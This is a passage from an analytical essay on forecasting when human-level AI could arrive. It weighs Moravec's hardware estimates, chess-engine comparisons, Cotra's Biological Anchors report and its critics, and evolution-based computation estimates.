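| 10¹⁴ (Moravec 1998) | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 2032 | 2035 |
| 10¹⁶ (Sandberg) | 2038 | 2043 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | 2044 | 2051 |
| 10²¹ (less than 10 percent chance of needing more) | 2067 | 2084 |

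Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 23 years of progress at the recent pace and 33 at the slower one. Better data on chip prices wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty is about the brain.

The choice of $1,000 matters too. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip that cost about $26,000 in 2025, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Many employers would pay that much for a machine that could do a skilled worker's job, so if Carlsmith's central figure is right, affordable hardware that matches the brain already exists. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Together those chips could perform around 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, enough to match 5 million brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or five brains at 10²¹ FLOP/s each.

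Unless the brain's rate is near the top of these estimates, something other than a lack of raw speed now prevents AI from matching people.

### Whether software follows hardware

The usual objection to hardware forecasts is that fast computers are useless without the right software. AI scientists told Muehlhauser that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could survive outside the laboratory, find its own energy and help build a home. Partly for this reason, he put very little weight on hardware forecasts. He also said that whenever forecasters allowed extra time for software, they seemed to have guessed the amount.

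Moravec knew about the problem, as did the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made a similar hardware forecast in 2005 and devoted a chapter of his book to software. Moravec argued that researchers find the software once they have computers powerful enough to experiment on. From 1960 to 1990, he said, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers had so little money that their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. In the 1990s the computing power available to them began doubling every year, and machines could soon read text, recognize speech and drive long distances.

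In 1998, Robin Hanson commented that he wasn't sure these examples proved the point. Many AI researchers had avoided fields such as speech and vision because those fields needed fast computers. They had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster hardware might not help with those problems. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest.

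Moravec replied with a simple model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs as much as employing them, and the price of computing halves every year. Their computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funders fire half the researchers and give the others computers twice as powerful, they reach that level in year 19. If the funders keep only ten researchers and buy each a supercomputer, they reach it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Even in his model, hardware sets only the earliest possible date, and the actual date also depends on how much work people do.

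Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, defended Moravec's approach in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He agreed that progress in AI depends on computing power, human labor and time, and that a good forecast should include all three. But computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and AI labor by only a few, so he concluded that hardware growth explained more of the progress. He conceded in 2021 that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts. Still, he thought the forecasts looked good for such a hard problem, because a boom in AI had begun at roughly the computing power that Moravec considered necessary.

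Some evidence for this comes from outside AI research. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In these fields, designers paid to increase their computing power faster than hardware was improving, and this gave them better results.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that software improves even when the number of researchers stays constant, because they keep making discoveries. She doubted that any realistic amount of computing power could make ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each method improves with more computing power only up to a point, after which researchers need a new one. He thought new methods mainly allow progress to continue as hardware grows. If so, hardware can drive most of the progress even though progress would stop without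 better software.

### What chess programs show

Researchers can use chess to separate the effects of better software from those of faster hardware, because old programs still run and can play against new ones. Christiano proposed such a test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, and Hippke ran several versions.

Christiano used Hippke's results to estimate what it would take to win the 1995 world computer chess championship. A team with a modern program could have won while spending about 50 times less on computing than the actual winner, and a team with modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less. By this measure, hardware has contributed far more than software.

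The answer is the opposite for the 2015 standard of play. Better software was essential to reach it, because old programs can't play that well on any realistic computer.

The answers differ because extra computing power helps less and less as a program gets stronger. In tests of the chess program Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Doubling from 2 million to 4 million added 79 points. A program that already searches millions of positions therefore needs better ways of judging them to get much stronger.

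*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports Hippke's comparison of Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, but affordable processors had become only about eight times as fast. Running the old version at eight times the speed closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap in ratings. Hippke also ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern machine against a recent Stockfish. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. Faster hardware accounted for only 23 percent of the improvement over this longer period.

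A forecaster applying this to AGI has to know which of Christiano's two questions is the right comparison. If today's methods could produce AGI with enough computing power, hardware trends are a good guide to when it will arrive. If those methods would level off first, as the old chess programs did, the date depends on a discovery that hardware trends can't predict. Chess can't show which question applies to AGI, because the chess testers already knew that the higher standard was possible and which program had reached it.

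### The cost of training

The brain's computing rate also leaves out training, which can take far more computation than a single use of the finished system. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played almost 5 million games against itself in training.

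Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected manufacturers to train robots on factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results into each machine. If the robots' own computers matched his estimate of the brain's computing power, a factory computer would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. xAI used more than 150 times that amount to train Grok 4, which was not AGI.

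## Estimating the computation needed to train a human-level system

Moravec's factor of 1,000 for factory computers was a guess. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to work out in detail what training would require. Cotra asked when an AI project could afford enough computation to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together count as transformative AI.

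Ajeya Cotra released her Bio Anchors report, which is more than 200 pages long, as a draft. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" because she had mostly worked on the structure of the forecast. Scott Alexander still calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

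### How the forecast works

Cotra combines four inputs:

1. **Requirement.** How many FLOP would it take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020? Nobody knows, so she spreads her probability over a very wide range of answers.
2. **Algorithmic progress.** How quickly do better methods reduce that number?
3. **Price.** How many FLOP does a dollar buy each year?
4. **Spending.** How much will the biggest project pay for one training run?

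The probability for year t is then

P(t) = Pr[R ≤ S(t) × D(t) × G(t)]

where R is the requirement with 2020 methods, S is spending in dollars, D is FLOP per dollar and G is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. If a project in some year can spend $10 billion, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP and algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, the project can do what would have taken 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. The forecast for that year is the probability that 10²⁹ is enough.

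This is only the probability that someone could afford the computation. As Karnofsky points out in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a project would also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to let the model practice the right tasks an enormous number of times.

### The six anchors

Cotra uses six anchors, each based on biology, to estimate the computation needed to train a human-level system. She gives each anchor a weight, which is her probability that it describes the smallest amount of computation that would be enough.

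| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 20 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's computing rate | 10³¹ | 20,000 | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's computing rate and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's computing rate | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million | 30% |
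| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's computing rate | 10³⁸ | 200 billion | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion | 10% |
| None is enough | | | | 10% |

Cotra assumes that if none of these amounts is enough, transformative AI won't arrive this century. The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and each anchor has a wide range of its own. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined estimate covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

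### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors 65 percent of the weight. She started from Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, since engineers' designs may be less efficient than evolution's. She then used the amount of computation existing networks did per parameter to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹, about 1,700 times fewer.

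A model that size needs a huge amount of practice. Cotra estimated the cost of training with this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. With Cotra's central values, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples and does about ten times as much computation on each one, so training takes about 60 times as much computation.

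H is the horizon length, which is how much experience the model needs to get one piece of feedback on its performance. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every word, while a model that wrote whole novels and was graded only at the end would get it once per novel. Horizon length describes training, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished system can complete.

Cotra's example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Suppose it has 3 billion parameters, does 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and needs an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds, to show how well it learns. By the formula, training it would take about 65 billion hours of play and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. Cotra thought this could explain why nobody had built such a model.

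Horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she divided the range into three parts:

| Horizon | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year |

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so she thought they would have to train a model to be good at learning. Evolution did something similar, but each comparison of how well two animals learned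 took months or years, because it depended on which one survived and reproduced.

She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into longer chains. Skills learned on short tasks can carry over to long ones. OpenAI used a horizon of about two minutes to train a program that beat leading Dota 2 players, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

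If training mixes short and long tasks, the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose the shortest tasks last one second, each level above is ten times as long, and the longest tasks last 32 years. If 80 percent of the examples are at the shortest level, 80 percent of the rest are at the next, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If 20 percent are at the shortest level, 20 percent of the rest are at the next, and so on, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

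Alexander argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is now progressing through tasks that take hours. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the horizon of its training. Developers train language models largely to predict the next token, which has a very short horizon, yet some of these models can now complete software tasks that take a person a week. This is evidence that short-horizon training works better than Cotra expected. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies also reward models for finishing whole tasks, and because models are still weak at learning on the job, the ability that led Cotra to consider long horizons.

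### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor needs much less arithmetic. A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to grow from a baby to an adult at peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

in that time. GPT-3's training used roughly a third of this amount. Grok 4's used 500 times as much, so if matching a human upbringing were enough, AGI would have arrived several years ago.

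Cotra never expected the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime to be enough. Existing models needed far more experience than a person gets: about 100 lifetimes for GPT-3, and 10,000 for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game *StarCraft II*. Babies may also have a head start from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. And training is more like manufacturing a brain than running one. When Paul Christiano compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, he found that the inventions typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources to manufacture.

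For these reasons Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and called the choice of factor somewhat arbitrary. She then considered past training runs. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, and many companies could have paid far more. If a slightly larger run could have produced transformative AI, she reasoned, someone would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This correction affected the lifetime anchor more than the others, removing about 30 percent of its probability and moving its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

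Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* expected the largest training run of 2025 to use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used six times that, which is still less than the median of any of the six anchors. But those medians are for 2020 methods, and methods have since improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it halved 7.5 times in the five years to Grok 4's release, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, nine times the median of the lifetime anchor.

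The estimated halving time ranges from 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, Grok 4's training was equivalent to only about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is below the median. It is therefore unclear whether developers have passed the median. If they have, the absence of a generally accepted AGI is evidence against the lower half of this anchor's range, but Cotra gave that half only 2.5 percent of her total probability.

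### The genome anchor

A human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is based on a whole byte for each DNA letter, but two bits are enough.) Evolution only had to find a good genome, which then directed the growth of a far more complicated brain. If engineers could do the same, their model would need about 750 million adjustable numbers instead of 300 trillion, and would therefore need far fewer training examples. Each example would take a lot of computation under Cotra's assumed horizon of 1 to 32 years, which is roughly how long natural selection took to test a genome.

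She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, which would have to perform millions of operations per parameter every second instead of the usual 1 to 100. She found the genome more useful as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon. But mice have genomes about as large as ours. If genome size determined the training cost, the video-game learner would have cost about $2 million, not $200 million, and someone would probably have built it by 2020.

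### From the anchors to 2050

In a 2021 article, Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks would cost around a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected spending to rise and costs to fall. She assumed that the biggest project would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and that this amount would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

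Under those assumptions, spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s and is about $500 billion in 2050. A dollar then buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the largest affordable run is about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If the computation required has halved every 2.5 years since 2020, algorithms are about 4,000 times as efficient as they were in 2020, and the run is equivalent to about 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

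That exceeds the medians of four anchors with a combined weight of 65 percent. The full model gives a lower probability, mainly because each anchor covers a wide range and Cotra limits the total gain from algorithms. Epoch AI's visual guide to the report gives the probabilities as about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. She moved it to 2040 in August 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

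She had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the amount required halved every 16 months on average.

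Cotra slowed this to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, but could not yet test improvements on a transformative model. She expected some readers to adjust the number in the other direction. Over 30 years, a halving every 2.5 years makes algorithms 4,000 times as efficient, while a halving every 16 months makes them about 6 million times as efficient. Later measurements for language models suggest a halving time shorter than 16 months.

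### Whether biology says anything about machines

In an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky argues that the method fails whichever numbers go into it. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we don't know the details.

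Yudkowsky's other main objection is that Cotra's estimate is likely to be too high. He argues that people keep learning how to build AI and rarely forget what they learn, so the computation required by the most efficient known method can only fall. In about 2006, someone calculated that evolution had used around 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain and concluded that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the number at once. He did not foresee that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's networks, would need less computation, but he expected that some method would. He thinks AI developers will likewise find a method that needs less computation than training a model with 300 trillion parameters.

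Cotra's model accounts for better methods as a steady fall in the computation required. Yudkowsky replies that a genuinely new method isn't just a more efficient version of an old one. If it were, he argues, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. He finds that absurd, and matches between old and new chess programs support his view.

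Alexander thinks events have mostly favored Cotra here. AI has improved since 2020 largely through more computation and more efficient training, and he sees no change big enough to invalidate Cotra's model, although reasoning models came closest. Yudkowsky's example of what a new approach might look like was "mixture of experts", a technique that uses only part of a network for each word, though he said he didn't expect it to succeed. Developers have since adopted it widely, and it has produced the kind of efficiency gain that Cotra's model allows for.

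But even without a revolution, Yudkowsky could be right that the report's forecast put AGI too late. He expected AGI before 2050 because so many people would be looking for shortcuts, and Alexander concedes that this reasoning has held up. Karnofsky also thought in 2021 that the report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive.

### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050, which fits a rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. He predicts that someone will still be publishing a biological estimate of 30 years when the world is two years from ending. He suspects that adjustable inputs such as algorithmic progress helped Cotra arrive at 30 years.

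Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing the report with earlier forecasts does little to undermine it. The forecasts described so far also don't fit the rule very well, since they should all have been about 30 years if that were simply the answer people find comfortable. Moravec's 1988 forecast was for about 50 years, the surveys of researchers gave 45 years in 2016 and 24 in 2023, and Cotra's 2022 revision left 18.

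His suspicion about adjustable inputs is harder to dismiss. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten looked into whether Cotra had chosen her inputs to reach a respectable date and came to think it less likely, because only one study of algorithmic progress was available to her. That explains her choice of source, but not why she assumed progress about half as fast as the study found. Her reasons sounded sensible at the time, but the change moved her forecast date later, and the evidence since then has gone against those reasons.

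### A long report that depends on a few numbers

The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism, that the forecast, though detailed, depends on one or two guesses. He thought the most important was that computation would keep getting cheaper for decades. If it gets cheap enough, even replaying evolution eventually becomes affordable, so the anchors hardly matter.

The model's output supports him on this. If computation becomes only 144 times cheaper before progress stops, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 falls from 78 percent to 34 percent. If it becomes another six times cheaper, the probability is 52 percent. Someone who accepts all of Cotra's anchors but expects chips to stop improving soon should therefore think that transformative AI this century is unlikely.

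Alexander replies that every forecast rests on background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that a calculation that makes them explicit can still be useful. But the assumption about chip progress is much less certain than the one about meteors. He agrees with nostalgebraist's wider point that Cotra put her effort in the wrong place. She spent most of it estimating the computation required, where no amount of work could have removed the uncertainty, and relatively little on algorithmic progress, where better data might have helped.

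Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, concluded that Cotra's model was overconfident. She gave the computation requirement a range of possible values but used fixed numbers for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve.

An example for 2035 shows what fixed numbers leave out. On Cotra's assumptions, the largest affordable run that year is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Ignoring her limits on total algorithmic progress, its value in 2020 terms depends on how often the requirement halves:

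| Requirement halves every | Worth in 2020 terms | Medians reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Lifetime |
| 2 years | 4 × 10³¹ FLOP | Lifetime, short horizon |
| 1 year | 7 × 10³³ FLOP | Lifetime, short horizon, genome |

A forecaster who assumes exactly two years gives too little probability to both early and late dates. Cotra published an aggressive and a conservative version alongside her best guess, so readers could see how much the date varied. But she based her headline probabilities on the best guess alone, and assigned less than a 10 percent chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

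A commenter on Cotra's announcement of her report, who called it the best thing ever written about AI timelines, sees its flexibility as a strength and compares the report to a climate model. Someone who thinks that data will hold AI back, for example, can raise the computation requirement and slow the rate at which it falls, which turns the objection into a disagreement about numbers. This makes the model useful for organizing an argument, but the date it produces is only as reliable as the numbers entered.

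### Birds and planes

A common objection to the lifetime anchor is that the brain is too complicated, too poorly understood and too efficient for engineers to match with a similar amount of computation. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo answered it with a comparison to flight. Birds are also complicated and efficient, and in 1903 nobody understood in detail how their muscles and feathers worked. The Wright brothers were still able to fly a simple machine once engines produced enough power for their weight.

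Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs whether or not a simple one would work. The brain would therefore look just as mysterious even if a large, simple network with a lifetime's training were enough for AGI. Its complexity is almost no evidence about whether such a network would be enough.

This answers the objection well but only weakly supports the anchor itself. Engineers working on flight could identify the quantity that mattered, an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and check it against the physics of lift. We have no comparable theory to show that size and length of training are what matter for intelligence, or how much of each is enough. Airplanes also do only part of what birds do. They fly faster and carry more, but they can't land on a branch or repair themselves. Today's AI is similarly uneven, with superhuman ability in mathematics but poor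 learning on the job.

Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky agree that a machine can match a biological ability with a completely different design. Yudkowsky concludes that biological quantities are useless for forecasting, but Kokotajlo considers them reasonable milestones because engineers have often succeeded once they had comparable resources. Training runs have now used 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs during upbringing, so the simplest version of the milestone, which sets the two equal, put human-level AI too early. Cotra's adjustment raises the milestone a thousandfold, and Grok 4's training used half that amount.

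### Whether the method bounds the date

Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the report useful because, in the words of the title of one of his blog posts, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training an enormous network by trial and error is a brute-force approach, and anyone who finds a cleverer one will build transformative AI sooner. Epoch AI therefore describes the date when brute force becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI. On this view, Yudkowsky's main objection is no longer a problem, because a method that needs less computation would only bring the date forward.

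That is a real bound only if brute force works. Cotra gives an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon amount of computation or less would be enough, and a 90 percent chance for the evolution amount, which is much harder to defend as a practical plan. She argues that few experts have good grounds to rule out success with a training run so much larger than any they have considered. Her argument is a reason not to be confident that such a run would fail, but it provides little evidence of success. The computation also has to become affordable, so the 34 percent result for 2100 isn't a bound if chips stop improving early.

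Even with Cotra's own numbers, there is a 22 percent chance that the requirement won't be met by 2100. About ten of those 22 points come from her assumption that no anchor may be enough, and the rest from anchors that remain too expensive. The method therefore supports the claim that transformative AI will probably be possible this century. It doesn't support the same claim for a much earlier date such as 2050, for which the model gives a probability close to 50 percent.

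Physical limits could also push the latest forecast dates back. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the recent growth in training computation to longer runs, and runs much longer than a year look unlikely. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* nevertheless estimates that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, with electricity as the first constraint. That is 20 times the lifetime median but a fiftieth of the short-horizon median. If algorithms keep improving until then at the rate Ho and colleagues found, a run of that size would be equivalent to about 7 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which exceeds both the short-horizon and genome medians.

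The method is much less informative about how soon AGI could arrive. Setting an earliest possible date would require knowing an amount of computation below which AGI is impossible, and none of the anchors provides one. Cotra excluded small amounts only because nobody had succeeded with them by 2020, and a better method could make them sufficient later. She also thought her model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the near future, because it leaves out delays such as regulation. Those delays could make an early date less likely, but they don't rule it out.

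## What evolutionary history says about the difficulty of building intelligence

Cotra's largest anchor covers the whole history of animal evolution and draws on a much older argument. Natural selection produced human intelligence without planning or understanding anything, so people, who can do both, should be able to produce it too. Moravec argued this in 1976 and compared intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects proved possible long before people mastered it. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence by natural means and that, if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

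### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. The one they call the argument from problem difficulty runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence isn't very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it isn't very hard for evolution, it isn't extremely hard for engineers.
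4. If it isn't extremely hard for engineers, they will probably manage it before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises but replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat natural selection's search in a few years. An evolutionary algorithm generates many variants of a program, tests them, and makes new variants from the best ones. If that claim is true, engineers could use such an algorithm to produce human-level intelligence without knowing how intelligence works.

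The first version of the argument needs separate evidence that engineers can do what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* gives some grounds for optimism. Engineers can use theory and plan ahead, while natural selection can only try out small random changes. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, none of which evolved in any animal. But natural selection had far more time and far larger populations, and it produced bodies that heal and reproduce themselves, which engineers still can't match.

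The second version needs a number instead, namely how much computation it would take to repeat the search.

### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Shulman and Bostrom start their estimate with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. Earlier evolution produced things like the chemistry that powers cells, which engineers can skip because computers run on electricity. They count neurons rather than animals because testing each variant is usually the step of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computing power, and testing an animal's intelligence probably means simulating its brain.

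1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total.
2. Other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10²⁵. Early humans hardly affect it. There were fewer than 10 million of them before farming, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons among them.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could cut this to about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, while the most detailed models of a neuron's electrical activity take about 10¹⁰.
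4. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life did.

The total is 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s with the lowest computing requirement per neuron, and 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s with the highest.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The high end is right, but the low end is a thousand times smaller than their inputs imply. To get 10³¹, they would have to simulate each neuron with 0.001 FLOP/s, which is less than any model they mention requires.

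The correction changes how far away the goal looked in 2012. The fastest supercomputer then ran at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, supercomputers would just about reach 10³¹ FLOP/s in a century and would need 120 years to reach 10³⁴. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a century of progress wouldn't be enough, which is clearly true for the corrected figure of 10³⁴ but doubtful for the 10³¹ they printed.

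Cotra's evolution anchor is a total rather than a rate. She assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

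Comparing Cotra's total with Shulman and Bostrom's range requires multiplying their rates by the length of the run. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a computer running at 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s for a year would perform 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's total is a third of the low end of that range, but about 300 times what the uncorrected low end would give.

The two estimates agree this well because both assume that all the world's nervous systems together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra reaches that figure by counting worms, and Shulman and Bostrom reach it by counting insects and assuming the least possible computation per neuron. Less favorable assumptions give a much larger total. Carlsmith's central figure for the human brain works out to about 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron. If insect neurons also perform that many, the total over a billion years is 3 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP, or 30,000 times Cotra's.

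Under Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and better algorithms, the chance of being able to afford even the computing power in her evolution anchor doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2090, as the blogger meanderingmoose notes in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*.

### Why the total may be too high

Natural selection favors traits that help animals leave descendants, and intelligence often doesn't help. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much of natural selection also had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the ongoing contest between parasites and immune systems and the removal of lethal mutations that keep recurring.

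Engineers could avoid much of this waste by selecting only for intelligence and making the tests gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom think this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to choose between these numbers. Cutting Cotra's total by 5 orders of magnitude would leave 10³⁶ FLOP, about 2 billion times what xAI used to train Grok 4, while cutting it by 25 would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in about ten seconds. The range is so wide that forecasters can infer almost nothing from it about when engineers could run the search.

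Existing AI provides better evidence that engineers can use much less computation than evolution did. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the world's animals perform as much computation in 50 seconds as Grok 4's entire training required. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, Grok 4 would be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. Cotra made the same point about AlphaStar, which used even less computation.

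Part of the reason is that gradient descent calculates how to adjust every parameter in a network, whereas evolution tries random changes and keeps those that work. Ahuja and Schmidt's review of criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reports that Marius Hobbhahn therefore thinks the evolution anchor should get about 3 percent of the weight in Cotra's forecast instead of 10. However, the comparison makes today's AI look somewhat better than it is. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the products of human intelligence, which evolution had to create from nothing. They also still learn much less efficiently than people do.

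### Why it may be too low

Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems, but a computer would also have to simulate animals' bodies and the world they lived in, including food, weather and other animals. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, lists three things missing from the calculation: a complex environment, a large enough range of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the environment. She thinks engineers could build such an environment, but that running it might account for a large share of the total computation.

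Estimates of the computation needed to simulate the environment depend almost entirely on how detailed it has to be. Running a world about as complex as the video game *Minecraft* for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹. Meanderingmoose argues for simulating everything down to the molecules. Counting only the brain's computation makes sense for learning within a person's lifetime, because the brain does that learning. But natural selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings, so the rest of the body and the surroundings can matter as much as the brain.

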